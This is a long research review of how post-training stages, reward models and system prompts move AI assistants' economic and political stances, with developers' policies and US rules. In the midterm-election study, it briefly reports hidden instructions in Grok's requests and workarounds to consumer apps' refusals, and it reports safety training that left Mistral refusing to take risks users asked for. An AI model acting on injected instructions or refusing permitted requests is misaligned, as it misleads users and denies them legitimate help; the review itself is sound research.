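A model's strong default position would matter less if users could easily get it to take another one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether one-sided training also damages *in-context steerability*, a model's ability to adopt a perspective on request. The paper distinguishes this damage from *default collapse*, in which a model nearly always answers from one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any.

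One study used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. It trained separate copies of each model towards each end of six scales, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even on work and family, two areas absent from training. With more training, they became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect in RLHF and DPO. When models wrote their own answers instead of choosing one, they kept the ability to switch sides for longer but eventually lost some of it too.

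In most failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested perspective. Only a small share of the time did they recognize the right answer but fail to give it. Fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly left the default stance in place. A developer could therefore repair a model's ability to argue for another side without first deciding which default stance it should have.

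If training on economic questions worked the same way, an assistant trained only on arguments for redistribution would gradually lose the ability to argue the free-market case. Finished assistants have evidently kept much of this ability, since they readily played the political characters in the experiment by Bućan and colleagues. Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many aims, so their result is better read as a warning about what heavier, more one-sided training would do.

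They also propose setting the default directly. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, for instance half the time each, and training maximizes the reward while keeping the model's answers close to that mix. In their experiments, this improved the reward on one cultural scale while moving the default on another closer to its target.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

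The best evidence on this stage comes from OLMo 3 7B's checkpoints from successive training stages. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) measures the model's values throughout post-training. The test uses 43,960 requests, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. Another model judges which value each response favours, and these judgments are used to rank all the values at every stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* describes the test in more detail.

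The ranking changed most during SFT on ordinary instructions and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of SFT on step-by-step reasoning examples, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning changed it little because all the rewards came from checkable tasks. That fits the value gap, since a correct proof earns the same reward whatever the model's position on rent control, and so the reward doesn't directly favor any position.

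GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for this kind of training, moved models' opinions in experiments by Liu and colleagues, where the reward depended on which group's answer the model gave. The content of the reward seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

The large change during DPO appears to conflict with the finding that preference optimization rarely alters values, but a project summary by MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, attributes most of the change to the model refusing less. Safety-related values rose in OLMo's ranking during SFT and fell again during DPO. A model that refuses less will also take a position on more political questions, which can make an existing lean more visible without changing its direction. The test covers values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation", so it can't show whether OLMo's economic stances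 moved.

DPO's effect on the ranking was fairly predictable. Without training the model, Sun and colleagues predicted which values would rise or fall from the differences in its internal activity between the chosen and rejected answers. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. A developer could try the same method on economic stances before a training run, though it may mostly detect the change in refusals.

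Less is known about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When Liu and colleagues trained small models to reason before choosing a survey answer, the models still learned the lean in the training data but amplified it less, staying close to the proportions in the data. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning examples, and the models had not gone through the long reinforcement learning used for current commercial reasoning models. None of these studies measures economic stances before and after that reinforcement learning.

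### From small open models to leading labs

One result from a leading lab agrees with the small experiments, though it doesn't cover political stances. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied Gemini's own SFT data to a version of the model that had only been pre-trained. They found that pre-training and SFT together accounted for most of the safety-relevant properties they examined, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning contributed less. The result surprised them, and they warn that it may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. It also isn't fully independent of the OLMo study, because Conmy and Engels worked on both.

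A lean may be hard to remove even after the responsible stage is found. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing SFT examples with an unwanted trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about dates, often works surprisingly poorly. If an economic lean behaved the same way, deleting the left-leaning answers about taxes and welfare would not be enough to remove it.

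The finding that preference optimization leaves stances unchanged is the least likely to carry over to leading labs' models, because it depends on public datasets whose answers differ mostly in style. A rater who follows a leading lab's rules may reject an answer because of its stance. The preferred and rejected answers would then express different values, and the experiments with opposite answers show how far DPO can shift a model's stances in that case.

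The effects of different training stages are also hard to separate. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with preference optimization. When a small model becomes neutral after SFT on WildChat, it may be copying preferences that human raters taught GPT-3.5. The same problem arises when labs use their earlier assistants to write new SFT data, because a stance that raters taught one generation of models can pass to the next through example answers.

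A stance that the chosen and rejected answers share cancels out of the DPO loss in a model of any size, but experiments on small models can't show whether, in practice, the stance also stays unchanged in large ones. Although the SFT results were similar for the larger and smaller Llama models, even the larger one has only 8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading assistant.

Checkpoints from each stage of a lab's training would show when its model's economic stances changed. One sequence would not be enough to explain the change, because each stage's effect depends on the stages before it. The lab would also need to train a few branches, as Google DeepMind did when it applied SFT alone, and as Liu and colleagues did when they reversed the order of DPO and GRPO. The lab could leave political questions out of one branch's preference pairs and report the results separately for taxes, welfare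 and regulation.

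## How training without a political aim moves economic views

A lab could remove every political question from its training data and still change its model's economic views. In one experiment, researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music. All the answers expressed the tastes of a stereotypical American conservative, such as a preference for country over hip-hop, and none mentioned a party, a politician or a policy. The model's economic score on the Political Compass Test moved from -8.38, near the left end of the scale, to 3.38, right of centre.

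Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), who report the experiment in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, suggest that the model picks up an implied identity from the answers and applies it to other subjects. Learning such identities is useful in pre-training because, for example, an author's taste in music correlates in text with their views on taxes, so one helps to predict the other. If the model's representations of the two overlap, training it to express one also makes it more likely to express the other.

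The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simplified reward model. Suppose it represents each statement as a list of numbers $h$ and computes a score $w \cdot h$, where training sets the weights $w$. Training on pairs of true and false statements pushes $w$ towards the average difference between them. The gap in score between a left-wing and a right-wing statement is then proportional to

$$(h_{true} - h_{false}) \cdot (h_{left} - h_{right})$$

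Training a model to score true statements above false ones doesn't shift its scores toward the left or right only if the difference between true and false statements has nothing in common with the difference between left-wing and right-wing ones. Suppose the true statements sound more like an encyclopedia than the false ones, and a left-wing statement about trade unions also sounds slightly more like an encyclopedia than its right-wing counterpart. The left-wing statement then gets the higher score, even though no training pair mentioned unions.

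### Economics answers that change views on crime

Graham and colleagues' main experiment used 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. They had Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, answer each question from a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced textbook perspective. Their prompt described left-leaning economics as a concern with market failures, bargaining power and distribution, and named Joseph Stiglitz and Thomas Piketty as examples. It described right-leaning economics as a concern with government failures, efficiency and incentives, and named Milton Friedman and John Cochrane.

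The prompt required dry academic prose and banned parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moral language about fairness or freedom. The right-leaning answer to the tax question describes taxes on capital and profits as especially inefficient, while the left-leaning one describes capital income and wealth as essential parts of a progressive tax system. The researchers reviewed every answer, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

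They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, without showing it the description of the perspective. Each copy then answered questions on ten other subjects, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the average score by -0.20, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.20. The shifts were -0.32 and +0.20 on criminal justice, and -0.13 and +0.20 even on cultural taste. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved. Three other judge models nearly always agreed on the direction of the significant shifts.

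Two further tests, the Political Compass Test and the Pew questions from the study by Santurkar and colleagues, needed no judge. The last column of the table shows how much more closely each model's answers to the Pew questions matched those of Democrats than those of Republicans.

| Further training of GPT-4.1 | Political Compass economic score | Agreement with Democrats minus agreement with Republicans |
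|---|---|---|
| None | -8.38 | 0.047 |
| Left-leaning economics | -10.00 | 0.072 |
| Balanced economics | -3.50 | 0.034 |
| Right-leaning economics | -4.00 | 0.008 |
| Right-leaning economics, rewritten in a chat style | 1.38 | -0.002 |
| Left-coded music | -9.63 | 0.076 |
| Right-coded music | 3.38 | -0.058 |

Training on the balanced answers moved the Political Compass score 4.9 points to the right, slightly more than training on right-leaning answers in the same academic style. The shift after right-leaning training on this test could therefore come from learning to write like an economics textbook. The slant mattered more on the ten other subjects, where training on balanced economics answers moved the average by only -0.05, a quarter of the effect of training on right-leaning ones.

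Graham and colleagues conclude that "balanced" economics still has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1. But the model started close to the left end of the scale, so answers that weigh both sides would likely also pull it towards the centre. Either way, a developer can't assume that balanced material will leave a model's economic stance unchanged.

Some of the associations seem superficial. When the researchers asked about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the copies trained on right-leaning economics picked right, clockwise or starboard more often than the original model, and those trained on left-leaning economics picked them less often. The choice between east and west did not change. This suggests that the model associates the words "left" and "right" themselves with economic perspectives.

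The training also weakened the model's resistance to prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average extremity of its answers rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after training on right-leaning economics. It also rose to 0.28 after training on balanced economics, so the increase is poor evidence of a right-wing identity.

### How much data it takes

Earlier studies showed that small amounts of openly political text can shift a model's views. *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that about 100 examples could do this, even on topics absent from the training data. *PoliTune* (2024) used fine-tuning to move open models deliberately to the left or right.

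Graham and colleagues extended this to data that a business might use. Training on 62 questions about practical finance, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, moved the ten-subject average by -0.13 or +0.15, depending on the slant of the answers. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy moved the average to the left by about the same amount. However, those answers take sides on pronouns, office attendance and pay equity, so the workplace dataset is less innocuous than it sounds.

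The effect does not depend on text written by a model. The researchers took 147 questions and answers from the websites of three right-leaning American think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation, and 92 from two left-leaning ones. Training on the right-leaning set moved GPT-4.1 by -0.07, and training on the left-leaning set moved it by +0.11.

Showing a model five of the economics examples in a prompt had less effect than training on them. Right-leaning examples moved its answers to new economics questions almost as much as training did, but hardly changed its answers on other subjects. Left-leaning examples shifted its answers on other subjects by 0.13 to 0.19. A developer could therefore use a prompt to preview some of a dataset's side effects with little compute, but would miss others.

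These experiments probably overstate what happens in ordinary post-training, where slanted examples are a small part of the data. When Graham and colleagues added one generic example for every economics example, the leftward shift halved to 0.10 and the rightward shift almost disappeared. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean, which right-leaning examples have to overcome. However, the few political examples in OLMo 2's SFT data mostly leaned left, the direction in which half the shift remained.

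Results on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights, were smaller and less consistent. Training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09, right-leaning economics by -0.04 and balanced economics by -0.06. But when Gemma had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, right-leaning training had a larger effect than balanced training. Both GPT-4.1 and Gemma were finished assistants before the experiment, so the results show that narrow training can move economic views, but not that it did so when developers first turned the base models into assistants.

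### Reward models trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for the same kind of side effect in reward models. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they asked which goal of post-training might produce a left lean. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics and compared the scores that reward models gave each side.

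Three public reward models trained on human preferences all scored left-wing statements higher on average than right-wing ones. Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. A true statement might be that the British Museum is in London, and a false one that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. They used four datasets of such statements and base models of three sizes. The resulting reward models preferred left-wing statements in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the preference was usually stronger in larger models.

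The researchers searched the training data for political content and removed the little they found. They also checked whether wording caused the lean, as it could if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-wing statements. A simple model that learned only from short sequences of words did not reproduce the lean, except on one collection written by language models.

The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of the general effect and the topic's own effect in the researchers' regression. Negative numbers mean that left-wing statements scored higher. The two columns come from different models with different reward scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

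| Topic | Reward models trained on human preferences | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Healthcare | -0.54 | 0.02 |
| Minimum wage | -0.60 | -0.01 |
| Income inequality | -0.38 | -0.07 |
| Labour unions | -0.67 | -0.23 |
| Renewable energy | -0.86 | -0.11 |
| Climate change | -1.37 | -0.07 |

Training on facts produced a clear left-wing preference on unions and renewable energy, but almost none on healthcare and the minimum wage. If truthfulness contributes to assistants' economic lean, it evidently doesn't do so on every issue. The models trained on human preferences favoured the left on all of these topics but not on taxes. Taxes were also the exception when Aldahoul and colleagues gave assistants survey questions. Their tax scale may be unreliable, but the exception is more credible because it appeared with two very different methods.

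Critics object that some of the right-wing test statements are false. Several climate statements deny that human activity is the main cause of warming, and a model that has learned scientific facts should give them low scores. Fulay and colleagues found that the lean remained after they removed political content from the training data, but this doesn't answer the objection because they didn't remove it from the test statements.

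False statements about the climate can't explain the preference on unions, which was more than three times as large in the models trained on facts. But statements about unions could also contain factual errors. A cleaner test would use only pairs of statements that express values, like one quoted in MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, where one statement supports a legal mandate for paid family leave and the other supports leaving the decision to employers.

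Fulay and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an assistant, so they found a possible source of the lean but did not measure a change in an assistant's stance. A reward model can score one statement above another with little effect on the assistant trained with it, for example if the assistant rarely writes either statement.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' scores with the opinions of social groups, using the Pew questions and a second dataset. How closely the scores matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on the model. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions, which suggests that a preference for certain groups' opinions is not limited to one developer's reward model.

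Some differences between models begin before any preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, such as care and cooperation. The base models already differed in the same way. Agency and communion are not political scales, but the finding shows that human ratings do not erase what a reward model learned in pre-training. Two labs could therefore train on identical ratings and still reward somewhat different economic arguments.

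### Side effects on values and risk-taking

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose a way to measure such side effects. A model judges actions in everyday scenarios, each of which supports or violates some value. The researchers compare its judgments before and after an attempt to change one target value, and divide the average change in every other value by the change in the target:

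$$\frac{\text{average shift in another value}}{|\text{shift in the target value}|}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid harm, and its score for avoiding harm rises by 0.40 while its score for redistribution rises by 0.10. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.25, which means the model moved a quarter as far on redistribution as on the trait the developer wanted to change. This ratio allows a fair comparison between light and heavy training.

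An average can hide connections between changes, so Chen and Shen also measure whether values move together from one scenario to the next. They call this coordination the "tax". When they steered four models with two to eight examples in the prompt, the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 while the change in the target value ranged from less than 0.1 to 0.83, so a large intended change did not require a large tax.

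The absolute size of the tax is harder to interpret. If it counted each value's perfect correlation with itself, it could not fall below 1. If Chen and Shen left those correlations out, their figures imply very weak correlations between different values, typically only 0.03 to 0.05. They used ten broad values, such as security and hedonism, and got these figures by prompting models, not training them. The method would be useful for studying economic policy, but these results aren't evidence that training for one value moves a model's views on taxes.

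Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) provide more direct evidence about economic decisions in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They fine-tuned five assistants on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb, and then gave them standard tests of risk-taking. In one, a model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet earns 15.5 cents on average, so a model maximizing its average return would bet all $10.

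Mistral 7B bet an average of $5.65 before this training and $1.05 afterwards. The fully trained version bet nothing even when the researchers told it to love risk. A version trained only on the harmlessness examples bet $9 under the same instruction, so the training data affected how easily a user could override the caution. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions went with a 2% to 8% fall in the willingness to take risks.

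Ouyang and colleagues treat this as a causal effect of ethical training, but most of the evidence comes from Mistral. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the ethical questions correctly before the training and barely changed. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the training did more than make the model more ethical. To isolate the effect of ethics, researchers would need to compare ethical training with training on the same number of unrelated examples, since Kamal and colleagues found that even neutral text can move a model's answers.

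The caution carried over to business forecasts. Mistral used transcripts of large American companies discussing their results to predict changes in their investment, on a scale from -1 to 1. Its average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001, meaning it predicted almost no change in investment. This caution does not obviously move a model left or right on economic policy. A cautious model might favour stricter rules for banks and a stronger safety net, but it might also oppose a large public spending programme or an untried tax.

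### Which causes researchers have tested

*Copying answers from other models* is the explanation with the strongest experimental support. When researchers changed the answers a model learned from, its stances moved. Bhatia and colleagues used Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and Graham and colleagues used slanted answers from Claude. Graham's team chose Claude partly to limit *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another's traits from text that appears unrelated to them. This is mainly a risk when both models come from the same base model. These experiments don't show how much of a commercial assistant's lean is copied, because that depends on training data its developer keeps private.

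Annotators have been a suspected cause of these shifts since Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models agreed most with groups resembling its raters. There is good evidence that a model can learn its raters' politics. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate classifiers on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents, and the raters' disagreements carried over to the classifiers. However, the raters were labeling comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, a subject far from economic policy.

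The choice of raters can matter even without a partisan split. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters whose answers were least consistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). Whether such changes favour left-wing economics is still unknown.

*Truthfulness* has been only partly tested as an explanation, since Fulay and colleagues measured reward models, not assistants. Facts could also produce a lean when the parties change their positions. The LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives the example of tariffs. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, but a questionnaire may now count scepticism about tariffs as left-wing. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lee and colleagues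 found that most models are less accurate on contested findings that favour markets.

The effect of written guidelines is harder to separate from the effect of the annotators who apply them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls for research on how much instructions change annotators' judgments. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a method that bypasses annotators by using a reward model to score answers on written criteria. The researchers change the weight of individual criteria, use the new scores to select answers for fine-tuning, and measure the trained model's political lean on 2,000 questions. If researchers applied the method to taxes, welfare and regulation separately, it could show which written rules change a model's economic views even though the rules don't mention economics.

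*Harm avoidance* is the most speculative of the five. The strongest claim for it is in the title of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). Harm avoidance could plausibly move models left if rules against harm and unfairness overlap more with left-wing moral concerns than with right-wing ones. But GPT-4 is heavily aligned and gives near-centrist answers, which is evidence against inevitability. Many economic questions also can't be clearly settled by avoiding harm. For example, both a higher and a lower minimum wage can harm some workers.

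Ouyang and colleagues trained separate harmless, helpful and honest versions of Mistral. Researchers could easily test whether harm avoidance causes the lean by giving an economic questionnaire to all three and to a version trained on unrelated examples. If it does, the harmless version should move furthest to the left.

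## What developers say they intend

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all say they aim for political balance. A brief search found no document in which any of them says what position its model should take on taxes, welfare or regulation. xAI, the developer of Grok, also promises neutrality, but it has rewritten Grok's instructions after its owner, Elon Musk, complained about progressive answers. Grok's answers on economic questions then moved to the right.

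### OpenAI's rule on objectivity

OpenAI's Model Spec has some fixed rules and some defaults, which users and developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two defaults that matter for economic policy. The assistant should take an objective point of view and present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. It should therefore give a balanced answer to a plain question about a wealth tax, but make the best case against the tax if asked to.

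According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally use system prompts to compromise objectivity in its own products, and to optimize answers for users' benefit instead of revenue. The promise about system prompts doesn't cover the example answers and ratings used in post-training, or the products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

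OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a training target, but acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, which it regards as a serious bug. A model that volunteers its support for rent control clearly breaks the objectivity rule, but one that supports it only because a questionnaire forbids a neutral answer may not, since the user has explicitly asked it to pick a side. A rule requiring balance doesn't settle which side the model should pick, and much of the evidence for an economic lean comes from questions that force a choice.

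OpenAI deleted the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. The company seems to have kept the aim, since it writes in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

### The traits that Anthropic rewards

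Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, should be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics. By default, it should not volunteer political opinions, should use neutral terms and should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults.

Anthropic has also published seven of the traits it has used in training since early 2024. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model more for answers closer to a written trait. One trait is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to withhold personal opinions on controversial subjects, such as abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice.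 A third is to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones when discussing cultural or social change.

None of the seven traits mentions taxes, welfare or markets, and the only explicit counterweight to progressive views concerns culture. Training on these traits could therefore balance a model's answers on abortion more than on the minimum wage. Anthropic could check this by comparing one model's economic and social leanings before and after the training. However, the published traits are only examples, and Anthropic revises them regularly, so other traits may cover economics.

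Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic promoted its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing may explain the publicity, but the traits predate that administration. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) still describes the same approach, with neutrality instructions in the system prompt to reinforce the training.

The constitution calls for several perspectives on questions where people lack an empirical or moral consensus, which leaves room for direct answers on other questions. For example, a model following this rule would plainly state economists' doubts about rent control, but it would give both sides on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a question that divided the Kent A. Clark Center's panel. Whoever decides which economic questions are settled can therefore shift a model's positions left or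 right without intending to.

The passages on concentrated power come closest to an economic position. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately, and compare this to an employee refusing to violate antitrust law. They also count "building better products" as a fair way to gain power. They object to fraud, coercion and secrecy, so their position doesn't imply support for breaking up a company just because it is large.

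### Meta and Google

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. It blamed the training data available on the internet and said it wanted to remove the bias. In practice, this means moving answers rightward, even though the goal is neutrality. Meta's explanation matches the view that the lean comes from pre-training, but the evidence for that view is incomplete. Meta did not treat economic questions separately.

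Google has published less. According to its overview of the Gemini app, Gemini is designed to give several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. This is close to OpenAI's rule, but the overview does not specify which answers Google rewards in training.

### How xAI changed Grok

xAI can alter Grok's answers within hours by rewriting its system prompt. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that media sources are biased. Grok then reportedly told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", partly because their policies "raise taxes" and increase dependency on government, according to Fortune (2025).

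Some of the changes to Grok came shortly after Musk complained. WUSF (2025) reports that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

The New York Times measured the effect of such changes in 2025 by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

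Of Grok's economic and social shifts, only the economic one fits what Musk had asked for. xAI evidently intended to move Grok in a particular direction but didn't control the result on each issue. The instructions The Decoder describes don't name any economic policies. They tell Grok to be "politically incorrect" or to distrust the mainstream media, yet its economic answers still moved, much as training on musical taste moved GPT-4.1's economic score.

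This experiment tested instructions, so it can't show what xAI's post-training does. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT and Gemini lean left in many other tests, so "neutral" here may still mean somewhat left of centre.

### Grok in PoliticsBench

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested a later version, Grok 4.1, and seven other models. Each model played a character in 20 scenarios, such as a local dispute over the minimum wage, and faced growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models rated the answers on ten traits, and these ratings combine into a score from -100 (right) to 100 (left).

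Grok averaged -7.81 and was the only model with a negative, or right-leaning, average. The others averaged between 24.79 and 38.64. Because Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios, its average is not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval about -22 to 7).

But zero isn't the neutral point on this test. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored 15.5. Measured from there, Grok is about 23 points to the right, and Claude, at 24.79, is only 9 points to the left. (The paper also gives Grok's score as -17.84 and -22.7 in other places, so the exact distance is uncertain.)

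Part of Grok's score reflects its style. "Moral certainty" counts as a right-wing trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one, although a socialist can be certain and a free-market economist can be nuanced. The judges rate each trait from 0 to 20, and the researchers subtract 10 and multiply by a weight. For moral certainty the weight is -1, so Grok's rating of 17.87 contributes

$$(17.87 - 10) \times (-1) = -7.87$$

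while Claude's rating of 10.04 contributes almost nothing. Together, the two traits account for about 14 of the 45 points between Grok and Claude in the paper's breakdown by trait. A blunter way of arguing therefore explains roughly a third of the gap.

Grok's economic results are less distinctive than its overall score. Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage, but so did Claude and one of the two Qwen models. It also opposed a carbon tax, as did DeepSeek. GPT supported both policies. Grok 4.1 may be to the right of its rivals, but Grok 4.1 Fast gave more liberal than conservative answers to the real users' questions in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues.

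Khetan and Khetan used a service for developers, which normally leaves out the consumer app's system prompt. If it did here, Grok's score reflects its training more than xAI's instructions. That would be a change from the version the Times tested, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's web searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to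 choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found that some of Grok's requests contained instructions they had not written. Grok's choices may therefore depend heavily on its sources and hidden instructions, regardless of how it was trained.

OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and required a recommendation, and that ChatGPT is objective by default. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps refused to answer, but that Parikh got similar recommendations from them with simple workarounds. OpenAI's reply is consistent with its rules, but it does not explain the strong preference under a forced choice.

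### What the US government asks for

President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) says the order targets models with "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion. This main example is cultural, and neither principle includes a position on economic policy.

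The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, defines neutral models as nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

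If a developer trains a model on ordinary helpful answers and the model ends up favouring higher taxes, the developer hasn't "intentionally" encoded that lean. The broader demand for neutral tools might still cover the model, but the guidance sets no test or threshold for neutrality. Under the exception for judgments that users can readily find, a developer could also argue that publishing its system prompt makes a partisan instruction in it acceptable.

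Every agency must obtain a vendor's usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for details such as system prompts, bias test results and the steps in pre-training and post-training that affect factual accuracy. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. A vendor that refuses to correct an identified violation can lose its contract.

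These rules are in force, though they exempt national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, added a standard clause to the department's contracts for AI services and extended it to subcontractors. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the government renews it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The political pressure has continued. In a speech on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics into their models' answers, according to Molloy's *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* (2026).

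### Intended, tolerated and unchosen leans

A developer can be responsible for a model's lean on economic policy in different ways. It may want the lean, may discover it and release the model anyway, or may never have chosen or noticed it. The model's survey score could be the same in each case, so telling the cases apart requires evidence about the developer's decisions.

An *intended* lean should be visible in the instructions to annotators, the reward criteria or the system prompt, and it should weaken when the developer removes the parts that encourage it. The main evidence for a *tolerated* lean would be developer tests that found it before a release, and records showing no serious attempt to correct it. An *unchosen* lean should appear even though the instructions are neutral and nobody selected training examples for their politics. Experiments on music and textbook economics show that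 this can happen, but not that it happened in a particular product.

A lean can also move from one category to another. If a developer accidentally gives a model a lean toward higher taxes, finds it in testing and leaves it in the next version, the lean was unchosen in the first version and tolerated in the second.

| Developer | Evidence about its decisions | Best-supported case |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Musk's complaints, new instructions, then economic answers further right | Intended push to the right, with unintended effects on social issues |
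| OpenAI | Objectivity rule; its own tests found that charged liberal prompts pulled its models furthest from objectivity | Unchosen at first; an imbalance known since at least October 2025 and partly corrected |
| Anthropic | Neutral traits since 2024; regular tests of even-handedness | Unchosen, with no public record of whether it has measured an economic lean |
| Meta | Public statement that leading models lean left | Known, with a stated aim of correcting it |
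| Google | A general aim of balance | Too little evidence to tell |

The evidence is strongest for xAI because outsiders could rerun its old instructions. For the other companies, the evidence is mostly their own statements, and a company that wanted a left-wing model would have little reason to say so. Companies keep the most useful records private, including annotators' instructions, examples of rejected answers and internal test results from before each release. Federal agencies can now request some of this material but don't have to publish it.

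Researchers have reported left-leaning answers from leading assistants since 2023, so a company that releases a new model without checking its economic stances has at least accepted the risk of a lean, though that is different from wanting one. A company may also reasonably decide that balanced everyday answers matter more than which answers a model picks on surveys that don't allow a neutral one.

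### Developers' own interests

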